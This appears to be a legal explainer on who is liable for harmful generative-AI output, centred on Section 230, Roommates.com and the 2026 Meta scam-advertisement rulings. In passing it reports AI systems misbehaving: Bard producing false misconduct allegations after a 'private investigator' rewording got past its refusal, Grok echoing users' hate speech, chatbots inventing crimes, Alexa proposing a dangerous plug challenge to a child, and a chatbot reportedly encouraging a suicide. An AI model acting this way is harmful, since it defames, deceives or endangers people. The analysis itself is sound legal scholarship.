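# Apportioning responsibility for harmful AI output between users and providers

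## What the user supplies, what the system adds, and what liability means

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Sometimes the output harms someone, for example through a false accusation of a crime or dangerous advice. At least two parties contributed to that output. The user wrote the prompt or uploaded the material that the system worked on. The provider built or runs the system and offered it to the user. Apportioning responsibility means deciding how much of the harm each of them must answer for.

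Much of the existing law on internet speech developed around a simpler arrangement, in which one person wrote something and a platform stored or displayed it. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) gives the standard American example, in which a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not. A chatbot doesn't fit this arrangement well because, unlike Facebook, it writes the content itself, though only when a user asks.

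Suppose a user whose bicycle has vanished asks a chatbot to write a post accusing a neighbour, by name, of stealing it. The neighbour is innocent. Responsibility for the post depends first on where its contents came from.

### How an output arises and who controls it

Most of the work behind that post happened before the user typed anything. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes this work as a supply chain. People make creative works, others turn the works into data, and a developer gathers the data into training sets and runs a training algorithm over them. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that store statistical patterns from the data. That developer or another may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. A company deploys the model inside a service with a text box. A user's prompt then starts generation,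 the only stage most users see.

A model's weights equip it to produce plausible text, which may not be true. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives the example of the question "What was Person A accused of?" A model fresh from its first round of training predicts a likely continuation, which here is an accusation, whether or not anyone ever made one. An early version of ChatGPT wrote that Lemley, a law professor, had been liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he has published articles on the subject. Developers fine-tune such models on answers that paid contractors write and rate, which makes the models more useful but can also make them readier to follow harmful requests. Users contribute nothing to training except any ratings or old conversations that the company feeds back into it.

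The model also receives instructions that the user usually cannot see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then "system" messages that OpenAI adds, then "developer" messages from the business whose product contains the model, and then the user's own messages. A customer chatting with an online shop's assistant may not know that the higher-ranked instructions exist, and the shop may not know what OpenAI has added.

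These instructions can change an output a great deal. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted hate speech. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact. Within days xAI blamed its own instructions. Willison (2025) reproduced one that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Another told it to follow the user's tone and context. According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, these instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech. The two explanations are compatible, since users supplied the leanings and xAI supplied the rule that made Grok echo them.

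Users contribute the photographs and documents they upload, though other people may own them or appear in them. Many systems also search the web and add what they find to the model's working text, so a stranger's web page can become part of the input too. The provider chooses the safeguards: the refusals it trains into the model, filters that screen the output, and the monitoring of accounts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that users deal with all these layers and not with a bare model, and acknowledges that training can never cover every situation. Users can sometimes get past a safeguard by rewording a request. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard declined to say what Henderson was accused of, but when the same question opened with "Be a great private investigator", it produced detailed and false allegations of academic misconduct.

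A model's output also depends partly on chance. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that a model typically draws each next word from a range of probable ones, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Two users could ask the same question about the same neighbour and only one receive a false accusation. The provider chose to offer a system that works this way, although nobody chooses the particular output.

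On an ordinary chatbot service, the user controls the prompt and the uploads, and the provider controls or selects nearly everything else. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) stress in *Terms of (Ab)Use* that the user's only way to stop a bad output is to change the prompt "and hope for the best". They also accept that nobody can say definitively whether a given bad output came from the user's input alone or from the model.

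A business that puts another company's model on its own website takes over some of the provider's control. It picks the task, writes the developer instructions and presents the assistant to customers as its own. It can also be liable for the result. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites a case in which a company was liable for what its chatbot wrote because its web page offered the bot as a user assistant. Control shifts further when a developer releases a model for anyone to download. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a developer who builds in the best available safeguards before release but afterwards has no link to any moderation system and cannot store the requests or outputs. Whoever runs the downloaded copy then controls much of what a provider normally would.

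### Preserving, elaborating and amplifying

Say the user has already drafted the post, which names the neighbour and reads "my nieghbour stole my bike". If the system only corrects the spelling, it *preserves* the accusation the user supplied. If it adds that a witness saw the neighbour wheeling the bicycle away at midnight, when there was no witness, it *elaborates*, because the post now contains a falsehood that the user didn't supply. If it publishes the post to thousands of people, it *amplifies* the accusation. A system can also amplify in private by strengthening a belief or plan that the user brought to the conversation, as when a chatbot spends an evening agreeing that the neighbour has always seemed dishonest.

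OpenAI draws much the same line between preserving and elaborating in its rules for restricted and sensitive material. Its models may translate, summarise or correct such text when the user provides it, so long as they add no disallowed content. OpenAI reasons that the extra risk is small because the user already has the text and could get it spell-checked elsewhere. This is persuasive for a translation that only the user will read, but less so for an accusation meant for publication, since a clean, orderly accusation will probably convince more readers than a garbled one.

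Elaboration is the more worrying case because invented detail looks like evidence. Henderson and colleagues found that false reports of crimes resembled real ones and included made-up quotations from reputable sources. The user may share the blame, because someone who writes "make it convincing" has asked for embellishment without supplying any. It would be odd to treat that person like one who asked only for a spelling check.

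Comparing the text before and after will not always show which of these has happened, so an assessment has to trace the element that does the harm. If the draft instead said "my neighbour took my bike", which could describe a misunderstanding, and the system changed "took" to "stole", that one word would add the accusation of crime. Harm can also arise without any change in wording. Google's search engine once answered a question about what to do when someone has a seizure with a medical website's list of things *not* to do. The website's words became dangerous because of how Google's software selected and presented them.

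### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Tracing the harmful element helps with only part of the legal problem. A court may have to decide whose content the output is, whether a legal exemption protects the company, whether anyone is liable under the underlying law (here, defamation), and how to divide the loss among the liable parties. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though people arguing about AI often assume it does.

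Commentators disagree about whose content a chatbot's output is because they look at different parts of the process. According to the Congressional Research Service, some hold that the programs compose their own output, so the provider has created it. Another replies that ChatGPT produces nothing without a prompt and builds its answers from material that other people wrote. Both descriptions are accurate, so neither settles the question alone. In May 2026, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) described American law on chatbot answers as still unsettled because the user's prompt shapes the output.

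Who supplied the content matters mainly because legal exemptions depend on it. Section 230, a US statute of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. The EU's hosting exemption covers a service that stores users' information, but the service loses that protection if it knows the information is illegal and fails to act. When an exemption applies, the claim against the company usually fails, although the user who wrote the material may still be liable.

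**A company that loses an exemption is liable only if the injured person can prove an ordinary case against it.** The Congressional Research Service makes this point about Section 230. Recital 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II* reproduces, likewise says that the act's rules establish only when a provider *cannot* be held liable, and that any basis for holding it liable must come from other EU or national law. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* describes the earlier E-Commerce Directive in the same terms. Much can remain to be proved, as an American case about a printed encyclopedia of mushrooms shows. The book wrongly depicted a deadly species as edible, and the court found the publisher not liable even though no internet exemption was involved.

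What the neighbour must prove depends on the underlying law. American defamation law requires a false and damaging statement that reached a third person, and some degree of fault. A private individual such as the neighbour generally needs to show only that the defendant should have known the statement was false. A public figure must show that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A user who made up the theft knew it was false. The provider knows that its system sometimes invents crimes, but has probably never heard of this neighbour, and Henderson and colleagues considered it unsettled whether such general knowledge is enough. If the user honestly and reasonably believed the output, it is possible that nobody is liable and the neighbour bears the loss.

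A court divides the loss only when more than one party is liable. Under comparative fault, it does so according to each party's percentage of fault. Contracts can then change who pays. Pandit and colleagues read the consumer terms of six services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) as they stood in November 2025. All six made the user solely responsible for outputs and liable for third parties' complaints about them, and none told users how to meet that responsibility. Such a clause might let a provider recover from its user, but it cannot bind the neighbour, who never agreed to it.

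Some contracts instead shift the loss to the provider. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that many providers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, against copyright claims over outputs. These promises have conditions; OpenAI's, for instance, does not apply if the user had no right to use the input. The paper proposes a rule more generous to users, under which the provider pays whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data. It distinguishes this proposal about who should be liable from the question of who would be liable under existing law.

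### The user as wrongdoer, innocent questioner or injured person

So far the user has been the one making the accusation. Users also come to these cases having asked an honest question, or having suffered the harm themselves, and the prompt is often the best evidence of which it was. Henderson and colleagues compare four prompts about a man named Brian Lee, each of which might produce a false report that he committed a crime:

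- "What can you tell me about Brian Lee?"
- "What crimes has Brian Lee committed?"
- A request for factual support for the argument that he committed a robbery on a particular night.
- A request for a story about a robbery by a person of that name.

If the system answers the open question with an invented robbery, the false assertion comes from the system. The same is probably true when the user asks what crimes Lee has committed, though that question presumes that Lee has committed some. The user who asks for a story knows that it is fiction, so no one asserts anything false unless that user posts it as fact. The request for factual support is ambiguous, because the user may want an invented case or may sincerely believe that Lee is guilty.

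A user can do much more to cause harm than write prompts like these. Henderson and colleagues imagine someone who works out an elaborate way around a system's safeguards, gives the system a script of abuse to improvise from, and connects it to social media to bully vulnerable people. The more such a person reshapes the system, the stronger the argument that they are responsible for the harm. The provider may still be liable, because a court applying a negligence standard could ask whether reasonable precautions would have prevented the misuse.

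A user who asks a fair question and receives a false answer can also lose their innocence by passing it on. Forwarding it to one friend makes the user a publisher too, in the legal sense. An on-screen warning that the chatbot makes mistakes may then count against the user, because it gave notice that the claim might be false. This could easily happen to the owner of the missing bicycle, if the chatbot invented a witness who supported an honest suspicion and the owner posted the claim.

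The injured person may be the user, with no third party involved. A ten-year-old asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested touching a coin to a partly inserted live plug. In Belgium, a man took his own life after six weeks of conversation about climate change with a chatbot called Eliza, which, according to his widow, had encouraged him to sacrifice himself for the planet. Neither user set out to harm someone else, but a company can still point to what they brought to the exchange, even if that was only a child's innocent request or a man's fears. In American suicide cases, the dispute about causation often depends on the victim's mental state, and Henderson and colleagues note that the current standards encourage defendants to portray the victim as unstable.

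## Roommates.com: the American test for when a website helps create content

A company facing an American lawsuit over harmful online content usually turns first to Section 230. Congress passed it after a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a libellous message on one of its message boards. Chief Judge Kozinski (2008) recounted in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* that the court considered Prodigy a publisher, much like a newspaper, because it had deleted some messages for bad taste. CompuServe, which had no chance to review what it carried, had escaped liability in a similar case. These rulings made it safest for a service to ignore its message boards altogether. Congress wanted services to be able to remove some posts without becoming liable for all the others.

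### The text and the elements of the defence

The central rule is Section 230(c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, under which no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". A "provider" of such a service can be any online service, not only a company that offers generative systems. Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for the "creation or development" of information online.

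*Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (Hartz, 2009) divided the defence into three elements: the defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must seek to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker, and the information must have come from someone else. A defendant who fails on any of these loses the defence, and most of the argument is about the third. Because the definition of an information content provider includes the words "in part", a single piece of content can have several providers, so a company can't win just by showing that a user helped create it.

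Section 230 does not cover some areas of law, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, so it is no defence to a copyright claim over an output. It protects users as well as companies. A user who repeats what someone else wrote can rely on it, but not for anything the user adds. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Goldman describes a Missouri state senator who reposted a false claim about the identity of a gunman at a Super Bowl parade and added a call to close the border. The court rejected the defence because the suit concerned the senator's own post. The bicycle owner who honestly reposts a chatbot's invented witness, word for word, might therefore have a defence if a court decides that the provider created the claim.

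### Three parts of one website

Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for rooms. Two fair-housing organisations sued the company behind it, alleging that it did online what a housing broker may not legally do in person. A trial judge dismissed their federal claims because of Section 230. Eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then heard the case. Kozinski, writing for eight of them, examined the website one function at a time.

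Before searching or posting, every subscriber had to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and state their preferences in a roommate on the same three points. The company supplied the answers in drop-down menus. Someone looking for a room, for example, had to choose between living with "Straight or gay" men, only straight men, only gay men or no men.

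The company had no defence for asking the questions, because it had written them. Its responsibility for the answers was harder to decide, because subscribers chose them. Kozinski accepted that subscribers were information content providers for their own profiles, but held that the company was one too, because it required the information as a condition of using the site and had written the limited set of answers. He compared the company to a broker who tells customers to say whether they are Jewish or go elsewhere.

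The company also argued that subscribers took the last step before publication. Kozinski replied that pressing the last button before a film appears does not make a projectionist its sole producer. His reply seems to answer the similar argument that ChatGPT produces nothing without a prompt.

The website then used the answers to decide who saw which rooms. It did not email subscribers who identified as gay men about rooms whose owners would accept only straight men, straight women or lesbians, and it did not email subscribers with children about homes that excluded children. The company lost its protection for this too, because it had chosen the criteria for hiding listings and forced subscribers to supply the information it needed, and because the hiding was itself part of the alleged discrimination.

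Registration ended with an empty box headed "Additional Comments", where subscribers could describe themselves and the roommate they wanted. Some wrote that they preferred white men, or that they were "NOT looking for black muslims". The company published these comments as written. It kept its defence for them because it hadn't told anyone what to write and couldn't separate unlawful preferences from lawful ones without reading every comment. The housing organisations argued that the earlier questions had nudged people towards discriminatory comments. Kozinski thought this encouragement "extremely weak", if it existed at all. He wanted close cases to go in the website's favour, since operators would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from lawyers claiming that the website had encouraged someone else's illegal conduct.

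Like that comments box, a chatbot's text box is blank and accepts nearly anything. But Roommates.com only displayed what subscribers typed in its box, while a chatbot writes a reply.

Judge McKeown, joined by two colleagues, would have protected the profiles and the search as well. She pointed out that sorting, searching and drop-down menus are everywhere online, and accused the majority of confusing whether the company had broken housing law with whether Section 230 protected it. The criticism has some merit, because the majority's test requires a court to identify what would make content unlawful before anyone has established that it is. In *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2012), the Ninth Circuit noted that its earlier opinion had dealt only with the Section 230 defence. It held that the housing laws do not govern the choice of a roommate in a shared home, so the company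 won despite having lost much of its protection.

### Material contribution and neutral tools

The statute does not define "development". Kozinski worried that a broad definition would cover almost anything a website does and leave nothing of the defence. He therefore read it to mean "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", as opposed to adding to the content in some general way. This is the material contribution test. A company passes it if it offers only neutral tools, meaning features that work the same way for lawful and unlawful uses, so that the person using them alone chooses the unlawful one. Kozinski gave several illustrations:

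- A person types "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine. The search engine keeps its protection.
- A dating website makes its members enter their sex, race and religion through menus and lets others search by them. It keeps its protection if it contributes to no illegality.
- A housing website lets people set their own criteria for the emails they receive. It keeps its protection so long as it does not require discriminatory ones.
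- An editor corrects a post's spelling, removes obscenities or shortens it. The editor keeps the protection if the changes have nothing to do with what is unlawful about the post.
- An editor deletes the word "not" from a message stating that a named person did not steal an artwork. The editor loses the protection.

Comparing the dating website with Roommates.com shows that a tool's neutrality depends on where it is used. Very similar menus can be harmless on a dating site but contribute to discrimination on a housing site, because different laws apply to choosing a date and choosing a tenant.

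The test also changed the explanation for an earlier decision. In 1999 an unknown person in Berlin created a false profile of the actress Christianne Carafano on the dating site Matchmaker. The person answered more than fifty multiple-choice questions, picking "looking for a one-night stand" as the reason for joining, and included Carafano's home address. Carafano received sexually explicit threats and spent months in hotels or away from Los Angeles with her son. Thomas (2003), in *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc*, held that Section 230 protected the site because "no profile has any content until a user actively creates it". Five years later Kozinski called the result correct but that reasoning too broad, since a company may contribute to illegality even when someone else supplies the data. In his view, Matchmaker had won because its menus did not make the profile more defamatory and because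 the posting broke the site's own rules.

He also reinterpreted *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a newsletter editor had published an email falsely alleging that someone owned stolen art. The editor did not lose the defence by making small corrections to the email. But if the sender had not offered the email for publication, the editor's decision to publish it was itself a material contribution.

### How later courts drew the line

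The website in *Accusearch* sold records of other people's telephone calls. The company passed customers' orders to outside researchers, who sent back records they could hardly have obtained without fraud, theft or a breach of telecommunications law. Accusearch argued that it had created nothing because the records came from telephone companies. Hartz, writing for the Tenth Circuit, answered that "develop" can also mean to make something visible or usable, as when someone develops a photograph. On that reading, Accusearch developed the confidential records by exposing them to the public.

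That definition could cover many websites, so Hartz relied on the word "responsible" to limit it. A service is responsible for offensive content only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". We would not ordinarily hold the builder of a highway responsible when a bank robber escapes along it. Accusearch, though, had sought orders and paid researchers it knew were using illegal methods. Hartz contrasted this with an earlier case in which America Online had bought stock prices from a vendor and some of them were wrong. America Online kept its protection because it had not asked for the errors.

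Even people who thought Accusearch deserved to lose criticized the decision. Tymkovich, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, agreed with the outcome but called the majority's reading of "responsible" and "development" an "unnecessary extension". He would have held that the claim concerned the company's conduct rather than its publishing. Goldman (2009), in *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, expected few to object to the result but warned that such loose language could expose online retailers to liability for republishing other people's content.

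*Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) concerned whether a website could become liable for users' posts by encouraging them. Nik Richie ran a gossip website, thedirty.com, where he selected visitors' submissions and added his own comments. Sarah Jones sued over posts about her. According to Raysman (2014), the trial court held that the site's name and Richie's encouraging comments amounted to adopting the posts. Justia's *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't* (2014) gives the resulting verdict as $38,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Sixth Circuit reversed and ordered judgment for Richie and his company.

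Proskauer's *Sixth Circuit Reinforces CDA Immunity, Reverses Lower Court* (2014) explains that the Sixth Circuit adopted Kozinski's test and rejected the idea that a website loses protection by selecting, editing or generally encouraging unlawful posts. A website loses protection only if it is responsible for what makes the content illegal. Butler's *Website operator immune* adds that taking the steps necessary to display the content doesn't make a website responsible in this sense. Jones had sued over statements other people wrote, and nothing Richie did made those statements defamatory.

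*Accusearch* and *Dirty World* both involved encouragement, but they can be reconciled. Accusearch paid for particular records whose disclosure was itself the wrong, while Richie invited gossip, which can be true or at least not defamatory. The line is less clear when a company works closely with people it knows are breaking the law. In August 2025 the Second Circuit considered EZ Lynk, whose online store offered software for customising cars, including programs that defeat emissions controls. The court held that the government had alleged enough to overcome the defence at that stage, because EZ Lynk had reportedly collaborated with the makers of those programs. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make sure their apps function. Similar arguments now arise over recommendation algorithms and advertisements. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*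 (Eslinger, 2026) reports a dismissal where the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the ads.

### The accused neighbour

If the user drafts "my nieghbour stole my bike" and the system corrects the spelling, the provider is like Kozinski's careful editor and should keep the defence. If the system changes "took" to "stole", that is much closer to deleting "not", and the provider should lose the defence.

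The invented witness also counts against the provider. But courts apply Section 230 to each piece of content separately, so the provider might have no defence for the midnight sighting but still have one for the user's original accusation of theft.

Publication can matter too. Suppose the user asks for private advice on the draft, and the system posts it to the user's social media account without being asked. *Batzel* suggests that the provider would lose the defence even if the system had not changed a word, because the user never offered the draft for publication.

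The provider's position is weakest when the user asks an innocent question and the system makes up a theft. The provider could cite the America Online case and argue that it wanted accurate answers and never encouraged this error. But America Online's mistakes came from an outside vendor, and the provider has no comparable outsider to point to unless the system took the story from a web page or another document.

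The most difficult case arises when a user types only "write a post saying that my neighbour stole my bike", names the neighbour, and gets back four paragraphs that repeat the false accusation without adding any facts. If a material contribution to the content is enough, the provider loses, because its system wrote nearly every word. But if the provider must have contributed to what makes the content illegal, it has a respectable argument, because the accusation came from the user and the system would have written a harmless post just as readily.

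Kozinski's wording supports the second reading because it refers to unlawfulness. However, he was defining "development", and Section 230(f)(3) also covers anyone responsible for "creation". He treated the two as separate ways to lose the defence and said that a website is a content provider for whatever it creates itself. A court could therefore decide that the provider created the four paragraphs without considering material contribution. This seems the more natural reading when software composes the text, but it is harsh if the user dictated the substance and the system supplied only grammar and connecting phrases. Judges in the website cases did not have to choose, because some outsider had always supplied or selected the disputed material.

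Section 230(f)(4) may also help to separate composing from lighter processing, because the services it covers include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or translate it. US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch drew on this list in February 2023, during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. According to AI Business' *The US Supreme Court, Google and the Future of Free Speech*, he said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and "is not protected". Matt Perault, a technology policy researcher, had already argued in Lawfare that Section 230 would not extend to AI-generated content. Gorsuch's remark was an aside during argument and binds no court, and the Supreme Court resolved *Gonzalez* that May without ruling on Section 230.

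### When a company loses the defence early

Courts have long called Section 230 an immunity, and Kozinski wrote that it should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as liability. On 10 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges took a narrower view in *California v. Meta*. The case arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but allowed others to continue, and Meta appealed at once.

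In American federal courts, a party must normally wait until a case ends before appealing. One exception covers a right not to stand trial, such as the immunity of some government officials, because a trial would destroy that right. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, reproduced on FindLaw, held that Section 230 confers no such right and is only a defence to liability. Meta pointed to Section 230(e)(3), under which "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law. The judges read this as a rule about which law prevails, and noted that Congress uses explicit words when it wants to prevent a trial. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions sometimes used the phrase "immunity from suit", but the judges said that none had decided this point.

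Companies can still win early dismissal. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the Ninth Circuit later upheld the dismissal of a Canadian news site's claim over its cancelled Facebook account. Under the change, a company whose early request for dismissal fails must usually exchange evidence, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court considers the defence. A trial judge can permit an earlier appeal, but the judge in the Meta litigation had refused to do so for an earlier group of claims.

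Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope argued in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that the decision made part of Section 230(e)(3) redundant and ignored Kozinski's sentence about legal battles, which came from a larger panel of the same court. She also predicted that small services, unable to afford years of litigation, would take down lawful speech when someone threatened to sue. Mike Masnick made a similar argument in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), describing early dismissal as the whole reason the statute works. In *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the privacy group EPIC, which had supported the plaintiffs, treated the ruling as a defeat for large technology companies.

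The argument about cost is stronger than the one about precedent, because Kozinski was explaining why doubtful cases should go in a website's favour, and nobody had asked the court in 2008 when a company may appeal. Losing an early motion could now also harm the provider of a generative system in another way, because the neighbour's lawyers could then seek the conversation logs and the instructions hidden from the user, which may be the only evidence of what the system added.

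## Bouck and Suddeth v. Meta: generating an advertisement compared with promoting it

On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal trial court for northern California, ruled on two lawsuits about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The investors in *Bouck v. Meta* alleged that Meta's software had written parts of the advertisements that deceived them, and Seeborg held that Section 230 did not block their claims at that stage. The financial advisers in *Suddeth v. Meta* alleged that Meta had spread advertisements in which scammers impersonated them, and Seeborg held that Section 230 blocked most of their claims. In both rulings he applied the material contribution test, which distinguishes helping to make content unlawful from merely displaying it.

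Meta was the platform in both cases, but only the Bouck investors also treated it as the provider of a generative system, with the scammers as its users.

### Two share frauds

Both schemes were "pump and dump" frauds, in which holders of a nearly worthless stock talk others into buying it, then sell once the price has risen. The Northern District of California's *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes an advertisement from an account called "AI Investment". It appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, offering a stock strategy that could return 30 to 40 percent a day. People who responded ended up in private WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers recommended the Chinese company China Liberal Education Holdings. Its shares rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025. Then the market learned that the scammers' accomplices had been selling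 240 million shares, and the price fell to 15 cents. The investors put their losses at more than $300 million.

In the other case, John Suddeth, a Florida investment professional, sued over a different injury on behalf of financial professionals whose identities scammers had used. According to the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the scammers promoted another Chinese company, Pheton Holdings, with his name, his photograph and statements they had invented for him.

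### Writing the advertisement

The Bouck investors pointed to three tools that Meta offers advertisers. Long extracts from the March ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) describe them:

- Flexible Format chooses which of the advertiser's images to show, in what layout, and whether on Facebook or Instagram.
- Dynamic Creative mixes the advertiser's images, videos and text into new combinations for different viewers.
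- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to change images, write variations of the text and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

The investors said the scammers had used these tools to produce at least 86 variations of the advertisements featuring Subramanian. Meta replied that the tools were neutral and that everything objectionable had come from the scammers.

Seeborg answered by citing an experiment in which a Reuters journalist requested an advertisement from Advantage+ Creative asking people whether they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool repeated that line and wrote new ones, including an invitation to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". The user had supplied the promise of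 10 percent returns, but the tool added the claim of a "proven system", which was false if no such system existed.

The experiment is good evidence of the tool's capabilities, but it does not establish how these scammers used it. They may have written the false endorsement and the promised returns themselves, and 86 variations could differ only in background and layout. No court has found that Meta's software wrote the words that deceived the investors. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true, and Section 230 is a defence that the company must establish, so in March the investors needed only to allege facts that put the defence in dispute.

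The main precedent supporting the investors was *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), also from the Northern District of California. It concerned Facebook advertisements that falsely showed the businessman Andrew Forrest endorsing cryptocurrency and other investments. Forrest alleged that Meta's tools determined what the finished advertisements looked like, and the judge found a factual dispute about how far Meta was involved. Seeborg read *Forrest* as accepting that Meta could lose the defence just by adjusting an advertisement's appearance to attract more engagement. He thought the Bouck investors had a stronger case because they alleged that Meta had also generated text and images.

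That reading of *Forrest* is hard to reconcile with the material contribution test. A brighter background may help a fraudulent advertisement succeed without making anything in it more false. The part of the ruling about newly written sales claims has a firmer basis.

### Spreading the advertisement

The advisers in *Suddeth* alleged that Meta approved the advertisements and used machine learning to deliver them to the people most likely to respond. They argued that Meta had developed the false message by "algorithmically amplifying" it. But their complaint said that the scammers had uploaded the false material, and it never alleged that Meta helped create it.

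Seeborg called the amplification theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". The scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' faces and invent their endorsements. Meta's delivery tools may well have helped the fraud succeed, but they worked the same way whatever an advertisement contained. He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a mother sued a website whose features had allegedly helped connect her son with a drug dealer. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), an underage boy sued a dating app after men he met on it assaulted him. Section 230 protected both companies because recommending a group or matching two people did not make the company a creator of what users then said to each other.

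Under these rulings, Meta's defence depends on whether it added to a message or only amplified it. Meta keeps the defence when it shows a scammer's advertisement to a million people, but it may lose the defence for a single fraudulent sentence that its tool adds, even if only ten people read it. The size of the harm matters when a court calculates damages, for example, but it doesn't affect who created the content.

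The lawyers' choices about what to allege also explain part of the difference. Both groups of plaintiffs complained about celebrity or expert endorsements in scam advertisements on the same two sites. The Suddeth scammers could also have used Advantage+ Creative, but the plaintiffs in that case didn't allege that they had.

A company can also use generative AI without adding anything to a post. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, contrasts *Forrest* with *Ryan v. X Corp.*, which the same court decided in December 2024. The judge held that X did not lose Section 230's protection by using generative AI to moderate content, and found no authority for the opposite view. The two decisions are consistent, since software that decides whether a post stays up contributes no words to it. If the software attached a note falsely calling the post's author a fraudster,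 *Ryan* would give X little protection.

### The Third Circuit's different view of amplification

TikTok's "For You" page showed a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She died after attempting it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, refused to treat the recommendation as neutral and held that Section 230 did not cover it.

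The Third Circuit began with *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that summer about state laws restricting how platforms moderate. The Supreme Court had indicated that a platform can be expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that a recommendation is therefore the platform's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect because it covers only information that someone else provides. On this view, the Suddeth advisers would have had a much better argument, because Meta's system chose who saw each advertisement.

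But the reasoning comes close to recreating the problem that the Prodigy ruling caused. If editorial judgment turns a post into the platform's own speech, services again have a reason not to exercise any. The Second Circuit had ruled the other way in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), protecting Facebook's algorithms even when they suggested Hamas content. The sequel to Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* uses *Meta v. Bonta*, a later case about feeds, to argue that if an algorithm that merely mirrors users' content is not the company's protected speech, the company should at least have Section 230's protection for it.

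The judges in *Anderson* also suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the challenge herself, because TikTok might then have looked more like a passive store of videos. That distinction is hard to apply to chatbots, because the user has usually asked for something, but the system composes the reply instead of retrieving it.

Trial judges elsewhere still protect platforms that carry scam advertisements. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports one such decision, made in June by a federal judge in Baltimore.

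### What Meta knew

After overcoming Section 230, the Bouck investors still had to show that Meta had aided and abetted the fraud under California law. This required showing that Meta knew of the fraud and gave substantial help. General knowledge that scammers use Facebook would not be enough.

Seeborg identified two points at which Meta might have acquired specific knowledge. One was its review of advertisements before publication. He considered the advertisements in this case "facially ridiculous" because a famous strategist was apparently giving away, through an unknown company, tips that could earn more in a day than American shares earn on average in a year. Meta answered that software does much of the reviewing, which Seeborg found "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software for this. The other point came earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement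 combining a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns.

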